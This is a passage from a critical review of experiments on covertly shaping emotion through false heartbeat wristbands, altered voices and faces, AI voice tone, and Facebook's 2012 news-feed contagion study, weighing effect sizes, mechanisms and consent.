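Azevedo's team tested the doppel, a 38 mm wide disc worn on the inside of the wrist that taps out a double beat like a heart's. Staff from Team Turquoise, the London company that developed the device, co-wrote the paper.

The 52 volunteers believed that the doppel was a new kind of blood pressure monitor. They sat still for five minutes while the experimenter recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. The experimenter then told them that the device would start measuring blood pressure and that any vibration was normal. Everybody's wristband began to pulse. The experimenter switched off the vibration after ten seconds for 27 people and left it on for the other 25, at about 20% below their resting heart rate. The vibration averaged 58 beats a minute, and the volunteers' resting heart rate averaged 76.

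Next, the experimenter gave the participants five minutes to prepare a speech about the use of animals in research, which they were to deliver to three or four strangers in the next room. All but one participant believed they would have to give it.

Both groups filled in the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory before and after the preparation. The part about current feelings is scored from 20 to 80. The average anxiety score on this part rose from 30.2 to 38.1 in people whose wristbands kept pulsing, and from 33.1 to 47.0 in the control group. The difference between the groups' final scores is a *g* of 0.77 (*g* is *d* slightly corrected for small samples), which is close to the conventional threshold for a large effect.

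That figure somewhat overstates the device's effect, because the groups' anxiety scores already differed by 2.9 points before anyone mentioned a speech. That difference could easily be chance, but it makes up about a third of the final 8.9-point gap. A fairer comparison is the rise in anxiety, which was 7.9 points with the pulse and 13.9 without it, a difference that was only just significant (p = .047). Skin conductance also rose less in people who felt the pulse (*g* = 0.54 during the preparation). This supports the anxiety result, because people can't easily adjust their sweating to please an experimenter. Heart rate rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

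The wearers felt the pulse for the full five minutes, but no one suspected what the device was for. Both groups had heard the same story, so an expectation of calm cannot explain the result. However, the experimenter knew who was in which group and may have treated the groups differently.

The other explanations are all still possible. The control group felt no vibration after the first ten seconds, so a fast pulse or an irregular buzz might have worked equally well. Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other speeds. They argue that the doppel does not work by false feedback, because nobody asked the wearers to attend to the pulse or compare it with their own. But a double beat on the wrist, from a device that supposedly measures blood pressure, strongly suggests that the beat comes from the wearer's heart. Azevedo and colleagues don't report asking the wearers what they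 thought the beat was.

The heart rate results don't fit the entrainment account well, because a heart that had aligned with a slow rhythm should have slowed. Azevedo and colleagues respond that heart rate follows slow rhythms less reliably than skin conductance and breathing do, and that preparing a speech raises heart rate anyway. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not measure breathing, so entrainment still lacks direct evidence.

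### Changing the story and the speed

Jean Costa and colleagues at Cornell University had already varied what they told wearers about their 2016 device, EmotionCheck, which looks like a watch and vibrates against the wrist. They tested it on 67 students who faced a stressful presentation. One group felt no vibration. A second felt a pulse that matched their real heart rate, and a third felt a steady 60 beats a minute. The researchers told both of these groups that the vibration represented their heartbeat. The fourth group felt the same 60 beats a minute without that explanation.

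People who believed the slow pulse was their own reported less anxiety than those who felt nothing (p = .014) and those who felt their real heart rate (p = .018). According to Sun and colleagues, the slow pulse kept anxiety low only when it came with the explanation. This result is consistent with false feedback and is evidence against both entrainment and distraction. Costa gave the same account in C4TBH's *Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid*. He said that unless wearers think about it, "you have the impression that you're actually feeling your own pulse."

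However, neither significant result comes from the most important comparison, between the groups that felt the same 60 beats with and without the explanation. If the students were spread evenly, each group had about 17 people, too few to establish anything but a large difference. EmotionCheck also fits poorly with the doppel trial, in which the pulse seemed to calm the wearers even though nobody told them it was their own. Perhaps the blood pressure story led them to believe it was, or perhaps one of the two results is a fluke.

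Costa and three colleagues then varied the speed of the vibration. In *BoostMeUp* (2019), 72 people took mathematics tests under pressure while a smartwatch simulated a heart rate different from their own. Those who felt a slow pulse became less anxious and scored better. Their heart rate variability, the natural variation in the time between beats, also increased, which is usually a sign of lower stress. A fast pulse had the opposite effects. If the vibration had only distracted people from their anxiety, the fast pulse should have helped too. The result favors either false feedback or entrainment as the explanation, but doesn't show which one was responsible.

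Wang, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Glasgow focused on fast heartbeats. In *Increasing Heart Rate and Anxiety Level with Vibrotactile and Audio Presentation* (2023), they had eight students watch a calming film of a train ride and then do three minutes of arithmetic, adding each number they saw to the one before it. The students did this four times, twice with a vibration of 120 beats a minute on one wrist. Their average heart rate was 84.2 beats a minute with the vibration and 76.6 without it, and their average anxiety score was 38.3 with it and 32.1 without. In a second experiment with 12 people, the false heartbeat was 30% faster than each person's resting rate and was delivered as sound, vibration or both. The researchers report that it could raise anxiety and heart rate whether people were doing sums or watching landscapes.

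The published statistics for the first experiment imply that the increase of 7.6 beats a minute had a standard deviation of only 1.8 across the eight students, which is surprisingly little variation for heart rates recorded at the wrist during a stressful task. The experiment also had no slow or irregular vibration for comparison, so the buzzing may simply have annoyed students who were trying to add. Anxiety was one point higher when the vibration was on the right wrist. All eight students were right-handed, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the vibration got in the way of the hand they were working with.

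The evidence that a false heartbeat can stir people up is stronger than the evidence that it can calm them down. Sun's team found that in every study they reviewed, signals of strong arousal tended to intensify the emotion people were already having. They declined to draw the same conclusion about signals of weak arousal because, although thirteen of the studies included them, few had a group with no feedback. If people feel calmer with a slow heartbeat than with a fast one, the difference may be due entirely to the fast one stirring them up. In a cycling experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, hearing a faster heartbeat made the effort feel greater, but hearing a slower one made no difference.

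Other results also cast doubt on whether slow pulses calm people. Zhou and colleagues found that a slow vibration changed heart rate variability but not the anxiety people reported. In a study by Macdonald and Pollick, people found a slow heartbeat less calming than other vibrations modeled on natural sensations. In *Self-representation in mediated environments* (2008), Tajadura-Jiménez and colleagues played heartbeats at 60 or 110 beats a minute while people looked at pictures. Listeners' hearts beat slightly faster than in silence, even when they heard the slow heartbeat. However, Choi and Ishii found that a slow pulse lowered heart rates faster than lights or sounds did, for example after people had been jumping.

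False feedback about people's bodies may not require a device. Rohrmann and colleagues told some of 60 men waiting to give a speech that measurements showed they were calm, and told others they were agitated. Men told they were calm reported the least anxiety, although the differences fell just short of significance (p = .07). Their heart rates rose the most, which a questionnaire alone would not have shown. If the anxiety result holds up, reassurance can improve how people say they feel without calming their bodies.

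Sun and colleagues rated only four of the 25 studies as good and judged 19 to be susceptible to bias. Most had 30 to 60 participants, nearly always students. When so many small studies report success, some unsuccessful ones were probably never published.

### Eight weeks of daily wear

All of these experiments lasted minutes, but people who buy a wristband will want it to work for longer. Bartlett, Frings and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Doppel's impact on Anxiety and Focus amongst adults with ADHD*, posted wristbands to people aged 18 to 25 who said they had a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some received the standard doppel, which they could set to 75%, 80% or 95% of their resting heart rate. The others received an identical device whose three settings were unrelated to their heart rates. In this double-blind trial, neither the wearers nor the researchers knew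 who had which version.

Of the 49 people who enrolled, 32 finished, 14 with the standard doppel and 18 with the comparison device. They reported wearing their devices for about seven hours a day. Average anxiety fell from 55.3 to 42.3 with the standard doppel and from 57.1 to 43.7 with the comparison device. Focus improved about equally in both groups. Linking the vibration to the wearer's heart rate had no detectable benefit.

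Bartlett and colleagues conclude that vibrations on the wrist help people whatever the rhythm. The trial cannot show this, because everybody in it had a vibrating device. The 13-point fall in anxiety might also have occurred in people without one. Many people join a trial when they are feeling especially bad and improve afterwards regardless. Those who found the device useless also had little reason to stay. The trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when changes in lockdown rules could have affected anxiety. Bartlett and colleagues point out that restrictions tightened as well as eased, but this does not make up for the lack of a comparison group without devices.

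The comparison device makes the paper's conclusion even harder to accept. The paper gives the device's settings as 0.2, 0.5 and 1 BPM. If BPM means beats per minute, as it usually does, the device beat once every five, two or one minutes, which is close to no vibration at all. If a wristband that hardly vibrates does as well as one that beats all day, expectation or the passage of time is a more likely explanation than touch.

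The trial was also too small to show that the heart-rate link is useless. At eight weeks, the standard group was 1.45 points less anxious than the other group. A simple calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points in favor of the standard doppel to about 7 points against it. The data are therefore compatible with a benefit as large as the one in the speech experiment, with no benefit, and with some harm. They do little more than make a benefit well above 10 points unlikely. The researchers had planned for 33 people by assuming what they called a medium effect, but the figure they used corresponds to a *d* of about 1.3, which is very large.

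Wearers' comments also show reactions that an average would hide. Some found that the vibrations irritated them or added to sensory overload. One person became anxious when taking medication because the pulse, which was intended to soothe, resembled their own racing heart.

Recent studies have used signals that follow the wearer's real heart. *Haptic Biofeedback for Wakeful Rest* (2025) tested whether the location of the signal matters. Twenty people lay with their eyes closed and felt a vibration, adjusted to their heart rate, at the wrist, hand, forearm or shoulder. In *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab tested whether feeling one's real heartbeat makes frightening films easier to bear. They recruited 30 people and analyzed data from 26 because of technical failures.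 Each person watched horror and comedy clips under three conditions: a Fitbit vibrated in time with their heart, played back a stranger's recorded heartbeat, or did not vibrate. The researchers had told all participants that the vibration matched their own heartbeat.

The vibration made no significant overall difference to how people's feelings changed during the frightening clips, and it did not help them count their heartbeats more accurately. The researchers then looked for people who might have benefited. Among those who said on a questionnaire that they calm themselves by attending to their bodies, the true heartbeat seemed to reduce the rise in arousal more than the stranger's did (p = .008).

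However, that analysis included 21 terms, and correcting for the number of tests raised the p-value from .008 to .168, which is no longer significant. Kim and colleagues say the finding needs a larger study, but elsewhere in the paper they write that the feedback "benefited only participants with high trait self-regulation", a stronger claim than the data support.

Many participants still liked the vibration. Ten described it as grounding or supportive, and six said it helped them control their emotions. As Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted, people offered a sensible theory of what a heartbeat on the wrist should do, but their ratings during the films did not support it.

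### Devices that need no attention

Most technology for changing habits relies on the user's attention. A posture monitor beeps, and the user has to notice, care and sit up. In 2015 Alexander Adams, Costa and two colleagues proposed an alternative, "mindless computing". Drawing on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, they argued that a device can change behavior without depending on attention or willpower if it influences the fast kind. The same researchers followed with EmotionCheck in 2016, and others have applied the idea to the sound of a person's own voice.

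Jain and colleagues thought that two kinds of thinking were too few, so they expanded an existing model of awareness from three levels to five. Subliminal processes are ones people cannot notice, such as changes in insulin or the effects of a well-masked picture. Preconscious sensations are ones people could notice but usually don't, like the feel of their shoes. Conscious processes are what people are thinking about. Metacognition is thinking about those thoughts, as when readers realize that their minds have wandered. The last level, which the researchers named metasomatic, is the interpretation of bodily sensations, and they placed false heartbeats there.

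They built a device for each of the two levels they had added. MoveU, the preconscious one, passes a weak electric current through the skin behind the ears to stimulate the organs of balance. Motion sickness seems to arise when the eyes and the inner ear send conflicting signals about whether the body is moving. On a virtual roller coaster, the eyes register motion that the inner ear does not, so MoveU supplies the missing sensation. Twenty people tried the ride with and without it. Their average nausea score rose from 4.1 to 8.1 with the device and from 1.9 to 15.5 without it. The researchers also took four people prone to motion sickness on a campus shuttle bus, this time using the current to counteract the motion. All four read for the whole ride with the device but gave up reading without it.

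Frisson, their metasomatic device, imitates the chill some people get from music or a moving speech. Three cooling elements on the wearer's back send a wave of cold down the spine for three seconds, and small motors add a one-second tingle at the top. Twenty-one people watched Charlie Chaplin's closing speech from *The Great Dictator* twice, once with Frisson and once without. They believed the study was about temperature and thinking. The researchers asked them to report only chills that came from within and to ignore cold from the device.

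People reported more chills with Frisson, including four who had felt none without it. The average intensity rose from 4.33 to 5.62 on a scale from 0 to 10. People also said that they shared the speaker's feelings more (8.00 against 7.19) and enjoyed the speech more (7.67 against 6.95). The higher count could mean that Frisson produced real chills, or only that it imitated a chill so well that people mistook the device's cold for one. The gains in shared feeling and enjoyment are more interesting but modest, and the study didn't compare Frisson with a device that delivered a different sensation, such as warmth, at the same moments. The test of MoveU has a similar gap, because nobody wore it with an ineffective current.

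The five levels are useful for sorting devices by how much attention they demand, but less useful for judging what wearers know. The people wearing Frisson felt the cold, and those wearing the doppel could have counted the beats, but they lacked an explanation. A stimulus at any of the five levels can come without one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their levels are fluid. They also cite the Kool-Aid experiment as an example of a subliminal effect on emotion, although it found no clear change in mood.

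Their design advice is sounder than the model. They tell designers to choose a sense that suits the situation, such as smell for a device used during sleep, and to consider possible uses, such as treating panic or insomnia. They warn against relying on a questionnaire at the end of a session, because the effects may fade quickly and people need a clear sense of their normal state to compare with. Bodies also adapt to repeated stimulation, so a device that works on the first day may stop working. The fourth piece of advice concerns ethics.

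### Whether wearers can agree to it

There is a good case for a device that calms people without their effort. Someone in the middle of a speech cannot stop to meditate or do a breathing exercise, and advice to relax can make matters worse. A slow pulse takes almost no attention, has few obvious risks, and stops when the wearer takes the device off. The wearer is usually the buyer. The doppel cost £175 when Bartlett and colleagues wrote about it, and its owners choose the speed of the pulse.

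Jain and colleagues think designers should tell wearers which mental processes a device targets and what it may make them feel. They also want wearers to choose the settings in advance, be able to stop the device at any time, and have a record of when it intervened and what effect it had.

Telling wearers that the heartbeat is false may conflict with making the device work. Sun and colleagues recommend making people "fully aware" of a link between the signal and their own bodies, even when the signal is false. They advise designers to keep the false heart rate close to the real one so that people don't notice the manipulation. A designer cannot follow this advice and tell wearers that the heartbeat is invented. Kim and colleagues describe EmotionCheck and BoostMeUp as relying on deceptive or delayed signals, and suggest that false feedback works through expectation.

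Whether informed consent would weaken the effect therefore depends on the mechanism. Explaining the device may remove the benefit if a slow pulse calms only people who mistake it for their own heartbeat, but not if it works by entrainment or distraction. The researchers in the doppel experiment reasonably hid the device's purpose to exclude the effects of expectation. Their result therefore comes from people who did not know what the device was meant to do, whereas customers do know when they buy it. The ADHD trial is closer to ordinary use, and in that trial the standard doppel did no better than the comparison device.

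One compromise is to ask for consent beforehand. A wearer could agree during setup that the watch will sometimes understate their heart rate, and then forget about it. Costa's remark about wearers who are "not really thinking about it" suggests that this could work, and many people would agree to it before an exam. But this consent is weaker than it looks, because people can only agree to effects they foresee. In the Frisson experiment, the researchers chose when the audience would feel cold during Chaplin's speech, and the audience felt closer to the speaker. Someone who agrees to have chills during films has not clearly agreed to be more moved by a politician's speech.

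The same motor can calm or excite the wearer. Wang and colleagues propose fast heartbeats to make games and virtual reality more absorbing, and a software update could turn a calming watch into an exciting one. A false slow pulse can do harm even when it works, because a wearer who trusts the watch may ignore a racing heart that is a sign of illness or danger. The record that Jain and colleagues propose would let wearers find out afterwards what the device did, but only if they read it, and these devices appeal to people because they demand no attention.

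## Voices altered without the speaker knowing

Wristbands add a sensation to the body, but experimenters can also alter one that people produce themselves, the sound of their own voice. As a person talks into a microphone, software can change their voice and play it through their headphones so quickly that most people take the altered voice for their own.

### Reading a story in an altered voice

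Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2016 as *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*. According to Waseda University's *How do our own voices affect our emotional states?*, 112 Japanese participants read a short story aloud while listening to themselves. After two minutes, software began to make their voices sound gradually happier, sadder or more fearful. A control group heard no change. Participants rated their mood before and after reading. Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice* reports that the researchers did not tell participants that the ratings and the story belonged to the same experiment.

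The software, DAVID, is free to download. *DAVID* (Rachman, Liuni and colleagues, 2017) describes four changes the software can make to a voice. It raises the pitch by half a semitone to make the voice sound happy and lowers it by 0.7 of a semitone to make it sound sad (a semitone is the step between neighboring piano keys). Vibrato makes a frightened voice tremble about 8.5 times a second. Inflection bends the pitch during the first half second of an utterance, so that a happy voice starts two semitones low, overshoots and settles. Filters make happy voices sound brighter and sad ones darker.

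DAVID makes all these changes in less than 20 milliseconds, which limits what it can do. Sad people tend to speak slowly, and happy people often raise their pitch at the end of a sentence, but software working this fast cannot slow live speech without an obvious lag or predict where a sentence will end. DAVID does not change the speaker's words or their timing.

Only 16 of the 112 participants, about one in seven, said they could tell that their voice had changed, and the researchers removed them from the results. The Asian Age's *How music lifts our moods* gives the total as 109. People who hear their pitch altered often shift it the other way without realizing it, but these participants did not. Aucouturier and colleagues concluded that people do not continuously check whether their voices express the emotion they intend.

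People who heard a happier version of their own voice reported more positive moods than the control group, and people who heard a sadder version reported less positive ones. The result for fear was less clear. Participants also had high skin conductance, which Aucouturier and colleagues count as further evidence of a change in emotion, though it cannot show whether anyone felt happy or sad.

If the remaining participants were spread evenly over the three altered voices and the control group, each group had about two dozen people. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only large effects (a *d* of about 0.8 or more), so this one could easily have missed a moderate effect of the frightened voice. Removing the people who noticed the alteration also complicates the comparison with the control group, which had no alteration to notice. The exclusions may have removed the most attentive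 listeners from only the altered-voice groups.

### Working out a feeling from one's own voice

Aucouturier and colleagues explain their result with self-perception theory. It holds that people infer their own feelings partly by observing their own behavior, just as they infer other people's. A man who hears himself sounding cheerful would infer that he is in a good mood. William James made a similar claim in 1890, writing that "we feel sorry because we cry".

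The man might instead catch the cheerfulness from the voice, as he might from a friend's, without inferring anything about himself. The results of the 2016 experiment fit both this emotional contagion and self-perception, because nearly everyone took the altered voice for their own. In *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed* (2021), Goupil, Johansson and colleagues therefore made the alteration easier to notice.

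The data came from 48 people, who each read 36 short scenarios aloud, such as receiving good or bad news. After each one, participants talked about how it would make them feel and rated that feeling from very negative to very positive. DAVID made their voices sound happy for a third of the scenarios and sad for another third, and the direction could change after every four scenarios. At the end, an experimenter asked increasingly specific questions and placed each person on a six-step scale, from "you intentionally manipulated my voice" to "my voice was absolutely fine".

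Seventeen people (35%) had noticed the alteration. Among the 31 who hadn't, a happy voice made the ratings more positive (*d* = 0.51). It had no significant effect on the people who noticed, or on the whole group. Unlike in 2016, the sad voice did not lower the ratings even among people who hadn't noticed it (*d* = 0.07), although it made them less confident in their ratings. However, a further analysis suggested that it made them see pleasant scenarios less positively.

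The 0.51 for the happy voice is a *d*z, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. The change was about a sixth of the normal spread in a person's ratings across scenarios. Participants were also predicting their feelings in an imagined situation, which may not match how they felt while talking.

Of the 31 people who reported nothing, 15 had changed their pitch in response to the altered voice, so part of the speech system may have detected the mismatch. The happy voice made no significant difference to ratings by people who had adjusted their pitch to it. This supports self-perception over contagion, since a cheerful voice should be just as contagious when it belongs to someone else. However, people were not randomly assigned to notice the change. Those who noticed may have become suspicious of the whole task, and a group of 17 is too small to rule out a modest effect.

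Both altered voices also slightly raised ratings of arousal. The high skin conductance in the 2016 study might therefore have been a response to hearing any altered voice. Goupil and colleagues think it unlikely that noticing a mismatch causes the arousal, because people who noticed the change were no more aroused than those who didn't.

The follow-up suggests that noticing the altered voice removes the benefit, and a patient who wore the headphones every day would have many chances to notice. Aucouturier's 2016 comment to Science Friday that the software might be "the ultimate tool for emotion regulation" therefore looks optimistic.

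### The same claim about faces

Psychologists have tested whether expressions feed back into feelings on far more people with faces than with voices. In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues had people rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. Those who held it between their teeth, which forces something like a smile, found the cartoons funnier than those who held it between their lips. *Kinds of Replication* describes how 17 research teams repeated this with 1,894 people. The two groups' average ratings differed by 0.03 points.

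The Many Smiles Collaboration, which included supporters and critics of facial feedback, published a larger test in 2022 with 3,878 people in 19 countries. Participants felt happier when they copied a smiling face or deliberately moved their faces into a smile. The evidence was less conclusive for holding a pen in the mouth, the only method designed to produce a smile without drawing attention to it.

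People who deliberately smile and then rate their happiness may guess what answer the experimenter expects. *SMILE, YOU'LL FEEL BETTER* (Kravljaca and Stanley, 2024) has the same problem. Its participants felt angrier and less happy while posing an angry face, but they rated exactly those two feelings just before and during the pose. Studies in which people hold a pen between their teeth still occasionally find an effect. In *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, people holding the pen this way rated happy faces more positively, but their ratings of neutral and angry faces did not change.

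Goupil and colleagues suspect that the pen experiment is unreliable because people guess its purpose, which is harder to do with an altered voice. That is an advantage, but the two voice experiments tested fewer than 200 people in total, and Aucouturier, Johansson and Hall worked on both. The pen experiment also looked convincing until many independent laboratories tried to replicate it.

### Altering both sides of a conversation

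Jean Costa, whose team had built the EmotionCheck watch, tested altered voices during arguments in experiments published in 2018. People who heard a calmer version of their own voice while arguing with their partners felt less anxious. In a separate experiment, people who heard their own voices at a lower pitch during heated debates felt more powerful. These effects may work against each other in a quarrel, because someone who feels more powerful may be less willing to give way.

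Lund University, where some of the 2016 researchers worked, suggested that the software might also alter the emotional atmosphere of online meetings. In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) did something similar with faces, using software to change people's smiles in real time during video speed dates. Partners felt more attracted to each other when the software aligned their smiles. According to The Independent, the daters did not realize the software was changing their faces.

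The alteration affected people's attraction to their partners even when they could not see their own altered faces. Presumably a partner who saw a warmer smile responded more warmly, and the person with the altered smile reacted to that. Arias-Sarah and colleagues also found changes in how the daters synchronized with each other and reacted vocally. A filter that changes only how someone looks can change how both people behave, and perhaps what they say next. Someone who chooses to use such a filter cannot consent for the person on the other end of the call.

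Smaller changes than these can affect how people remember a conversation. In *Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile* (Oh, Bailenson and colleagues, 2016), pairs talked through avatars that copied their facial expressions. When the avatars slightly exaggerated the smiles, people used more positive words to describe the interaction afterwards.

### AI with the same words and a different expression

Developers can have an AI speak the same sentence in many tones, which should make it easy to test the effect of delivery while keeping the words the same. Few experiments have done this. The closest ones measured people's certainty, impressions or choices, so they don't show whether the AI's expression changed anyone's mood.

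An early example used animated text instead of a voice. In *Anger Speaks Louder?* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave people moral dilemmas, such as whether to pay a ransom that would save a hostage but fund more violence. Participants made a decision and rated their certainty. An AI assistant then argued against their choice in 30 to 35 words, and they decided again. GPT-4o wrote the replies in unemotional language, and every group saw the same ones. The speech bubble around the reply moved in a way that suggested anger for one group and sadness for another, and it stayed still for the rest.

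The researchers analyzed data from 142 of the 147 people who finished. On a scale from −3 to 3, certainty moved away from the first decision by an average of 0.34 points with the plain bubble, 0.45 with the sad one and 0.81 with the angry one. Only the angry bubble differed significantly from the plain one, and the published figures imply a *d* of roughly 0.6. Only 9% to 18% of people changed their original decision, depending on the dilemma.

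Participants could see the bubbles, and most recognized the intended emotion, but they judged its influence on them inaccurately. Men reported more influence from the angry assistant on their moral thinking than women did, although it shifted certainty about equally in both. Nisbett and Wilson's account would explain this if participants were relying on their beliefs about whom anger affects.

The experiment does not show that anger caused the effect. An angry bubble may draw more attention to the argument inside it, although the sad bubble also moved and had less effect. Zhang and colleagues asked participants about their mood, but used the answers only to adjust the other results. The assistant also disagreed with every participant, so an angry bubble might have a different effect when the reply agrees with the user.

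In *EmojiVoice* (2025), people watched a robot hold a short scripted conversation in three voices, two expressive and one flat. Both expressive voices made a better social impression than the flat one, which viewers thought sounded tired. Viewers judged the robot but did not report how they felt themselves.

The most striking results come from China, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, tested synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin on 36 people. They varied how authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant the voice sounded. In a question-answering task designed to get people to accept false information, an authoritative voice raised selection rates from 22.7% to 77.3%. In a shopping task, it raised them from 2.9% to 61.7%. The paper describes the second change as an increase of 2,027.6%, which is so high largely because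 the starting rate was so low. Still, a shift of more than half of all choices is a very large effect for a tone of voice, and somebody should repeat the experiment with more people before anyone relies on the number. An overly urgent voice sometimes provoked resistance.

Other recent work measures mood or emotional expression without isolating the voice. In *Beyond Words* (2026), people's mood averaged 5.22 with one voice assistant, and 3.84 and 3.82 with two others. The first assistant barely changed people's initial mood, while the other two lowered it, so the study is stronger evidence that a disagreeable assistant can worsen mood than that a pleasant one can improve it. However, it compared whole personas, which can differ in what the assistant says as well as how it sounds.

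*Sympatheia* (2026) presents a voice assistant that deliberately adapts both its words and its voice to the user's emotions. Human raters heard a spoken question, read how the user felt and scored the replies. They were told to give high scores only to replies that acknowledged the feeling and adjusted both tone and content to it. This is a sensible way to judge a product, but it rewards developers for changing the words along with the voice. A month-long trial that compared text and voice chatbots lasted far longer than any of these experiments, but its conversations could vary freely.

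Noticing a tone may protect people less when the voice belongs to someone else. *Voice Persuades* (2019) reports four experiments in which human speakers tried to persuade listeners by changing their pitch, volume and other qualities of the voice. Listeners' attitudes and choices shifted even when they detected the attempt, because the speakers seemed more confident and no less sincere. In Goupil's experiment, noticing seemed to cancel the effect because people stopped treating the voice as evidence about themselves. Users already know that an assistant's voice is not their own, so telling them that a company has tuned it would not remove the effect in the same way.

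## Facebook's 2012 emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of people's news feeds and counted the emotional words in what those people then wrote. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University. They wanted to know whether emotional contagion, or catching feelings from other people, can happen through text alone. Nobody told the 689,003 people involved about the experiment.

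### What users stopped seeing

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported two parallel experiments, one that reduced the number of positive posts in people's feeds and one that reduced the number of negative posts. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. Whenever a person loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. An omitted post could appear the next time the feed loaded, and it stayed throughout on the page of the friend who wrote it.

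Removing posts also leaves people with less to read, which might itself change what they write. Each experiment therefore had a control group whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random. The two control groups needed different removal rates because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones. Someone who lost 10% of positive posts was compared with someone who lost 4.68% of all posts at random, while the equivalent figure in the negative experiment was 2.24%. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week.

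The experiment changed content as well as emotional tone. If a friend wrote "so happy, we got the house" and Facebook left the post out of a user's feed, the user missed both the happiness and the news about the house. The control groups lost as many posts, but not the same kind of news. In the experiments with hidden faces and altered voices, the content stayed the same. To test tone alone, Facebook would have had to show everyone the same news, worded more emotionally for some users than for others.

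### One word in a thousand

When Facebook removed positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. The published totals imply that the average person wrote about 200 words that week, so the change was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

| Posts removed | Words counted | Change in share of words | Rough equivalent over the week |
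|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.10 points | One fewer for every 5 people |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 points | One more for every 13 people |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 points | One fewer for every 7 people |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 points | One more for every 8 people |

The largest effect size (*d*) was 0.02. At that size, the average person in the higher-scoring group would outscore 50.8% of the lower-scoring group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Pew Research Center summed up the finding as "not much, actually". Yarkoni (*In defense of Facebook*, 2014) compared the effect to making American men a twentieth of an inch taller.

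Such a small difference can still be statistically significant because chance differences between groups shrink as the groups grow. With 155,000 people in each group, the typical chance difference is √(2 ÷ 155,000), or about 0.0036 standard deviations. An effect of 0.02 is more than five times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 25 people per group, the typical chance difference would be 0.28, and an effect of 0.02 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

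The increases in the opposite emotion are less certain than the decreases. The paper gives a p-value below 0.003 for the rise in positive words, but the reported test statistic (2.19) corresponds to about 0.03. For the rise in negative words, the printed effect size of 0.001 is smaller than the test statistic implies, which is about 0.01.

Showing people fewer positive posts also reduced the number of words they wrote by 3.3% compared with their control group, while showing them fewer negative posts reduced it by only 0.3%.

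### What a tiny average means for a billion users

Kramer and colleagues argued that even an effect of 0.001 matters on a site as large as Facebook, where in early 2013 it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That figure doesn't measure how much any one person changed. An article in The Conversation mistook the 0.1%, which was a share of words, for a share of Facebook's 1.28 billion users, which would be more than a million people.

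Kramer and colleagues reported only averages, which could also fit different patterns. Everyone may have shifted by 0.02 standard deviations, which nobody would feel. Or 2% of people may have shifted by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all, which would mean a marked change in about 3,000 people in a group of 155,000.

Tiny shifts in mood can matter when many people are near a threshold. Suppose that people's moods follow a bell curve and that 5% of people feel bad enough to need help. If everyone's mood dropped by 0.02 standard deviations, that share would rise to about 5.2%, or roughly two million more people in every billion. But the drop would have to last, and Facebook measured only the words people posted over one week.

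### Whether anyone felt different

The paper's first sentence describes emotional contagion as "leading people to experience the same emotions without their awareness". The researchers concluded that their results showed this, but they didn't ask users how they felt or whether they had noticed anything odd in their feeds. Users could hardly have noticed which posts were missing, but that doesn't show that their feelings changed.

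Kramer and colleagues defended word counts by citing research that linked them to people's reports of their well-being. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) found less support for this link in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into ...*, which used four studies that had asked young adults how they felt throughout the day. Their answers and the emotional words they used on Facebook did not predict each other. Simulations with more and more observations did produce significant relationships, but half were in the wrong direction. Human judges who read the posts could predict how the writers felt, so the posts contained clues that a simple word count misses.

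People may also adjust what they write out of tact. Yarkoni imagines logging on to post about an "awesome day" at the beach, then seeing that an acquaintance's father has just died. He might decide not to post without feeling any sadder. It would not take many such decisions to remove one positive word for every five people.

Kramer later explained, as quoted in Yarkoni's *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, that Facebook had wanted to investigate the common worry that seeing friends' good news makes people feel "negative or left out". The paper on the experiment presents its results as evidence against this. But a user who envies a friend's holiday photos may respond with cheerful posts of their own, which a word count would score as happiness.

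### The argument against mimicry

Kramer and colleagues accepted that mimicry, in which people repeat the kinds of words they have just read, could explain part of the result, such as why people used fewer negative words when they saw fewer negative posts. They argued that it could not explain why the same people also used more positive words, since Facebook had not added any positive posts.

Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, pointed out that removing one kind of post raises the share of the other. In a feed of 1,000 posts, for example, 468 might be positive, 224 negative and 308 neutral. If Facebook removes half the positive posts, 766 posts remain, and the negative share rises from 22% to 29%. A user who copies or conforms to this mix will write more negatively without feeling worse. Some posts contain both kinds of words, so removing positive posts also removes some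 negative ones. Kramer told Panger that he didn't know how many posts were mixed. Unless mixed posts were very common, Panger's objection defeats the main argument against mimicry.

Kramer and colleagues also argued that people were not just reacting to their friends' news. Bad news usually gets a stronger response than good news, they reasoned, but removing positive and negative posts had effects of about the same size. This is weak evidence because a post counted as negative if it contained at least one negative word, so many of the "negative" posts may have been complaints about traffic rather than bad news.

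### Rain in New York and a week on Twitter

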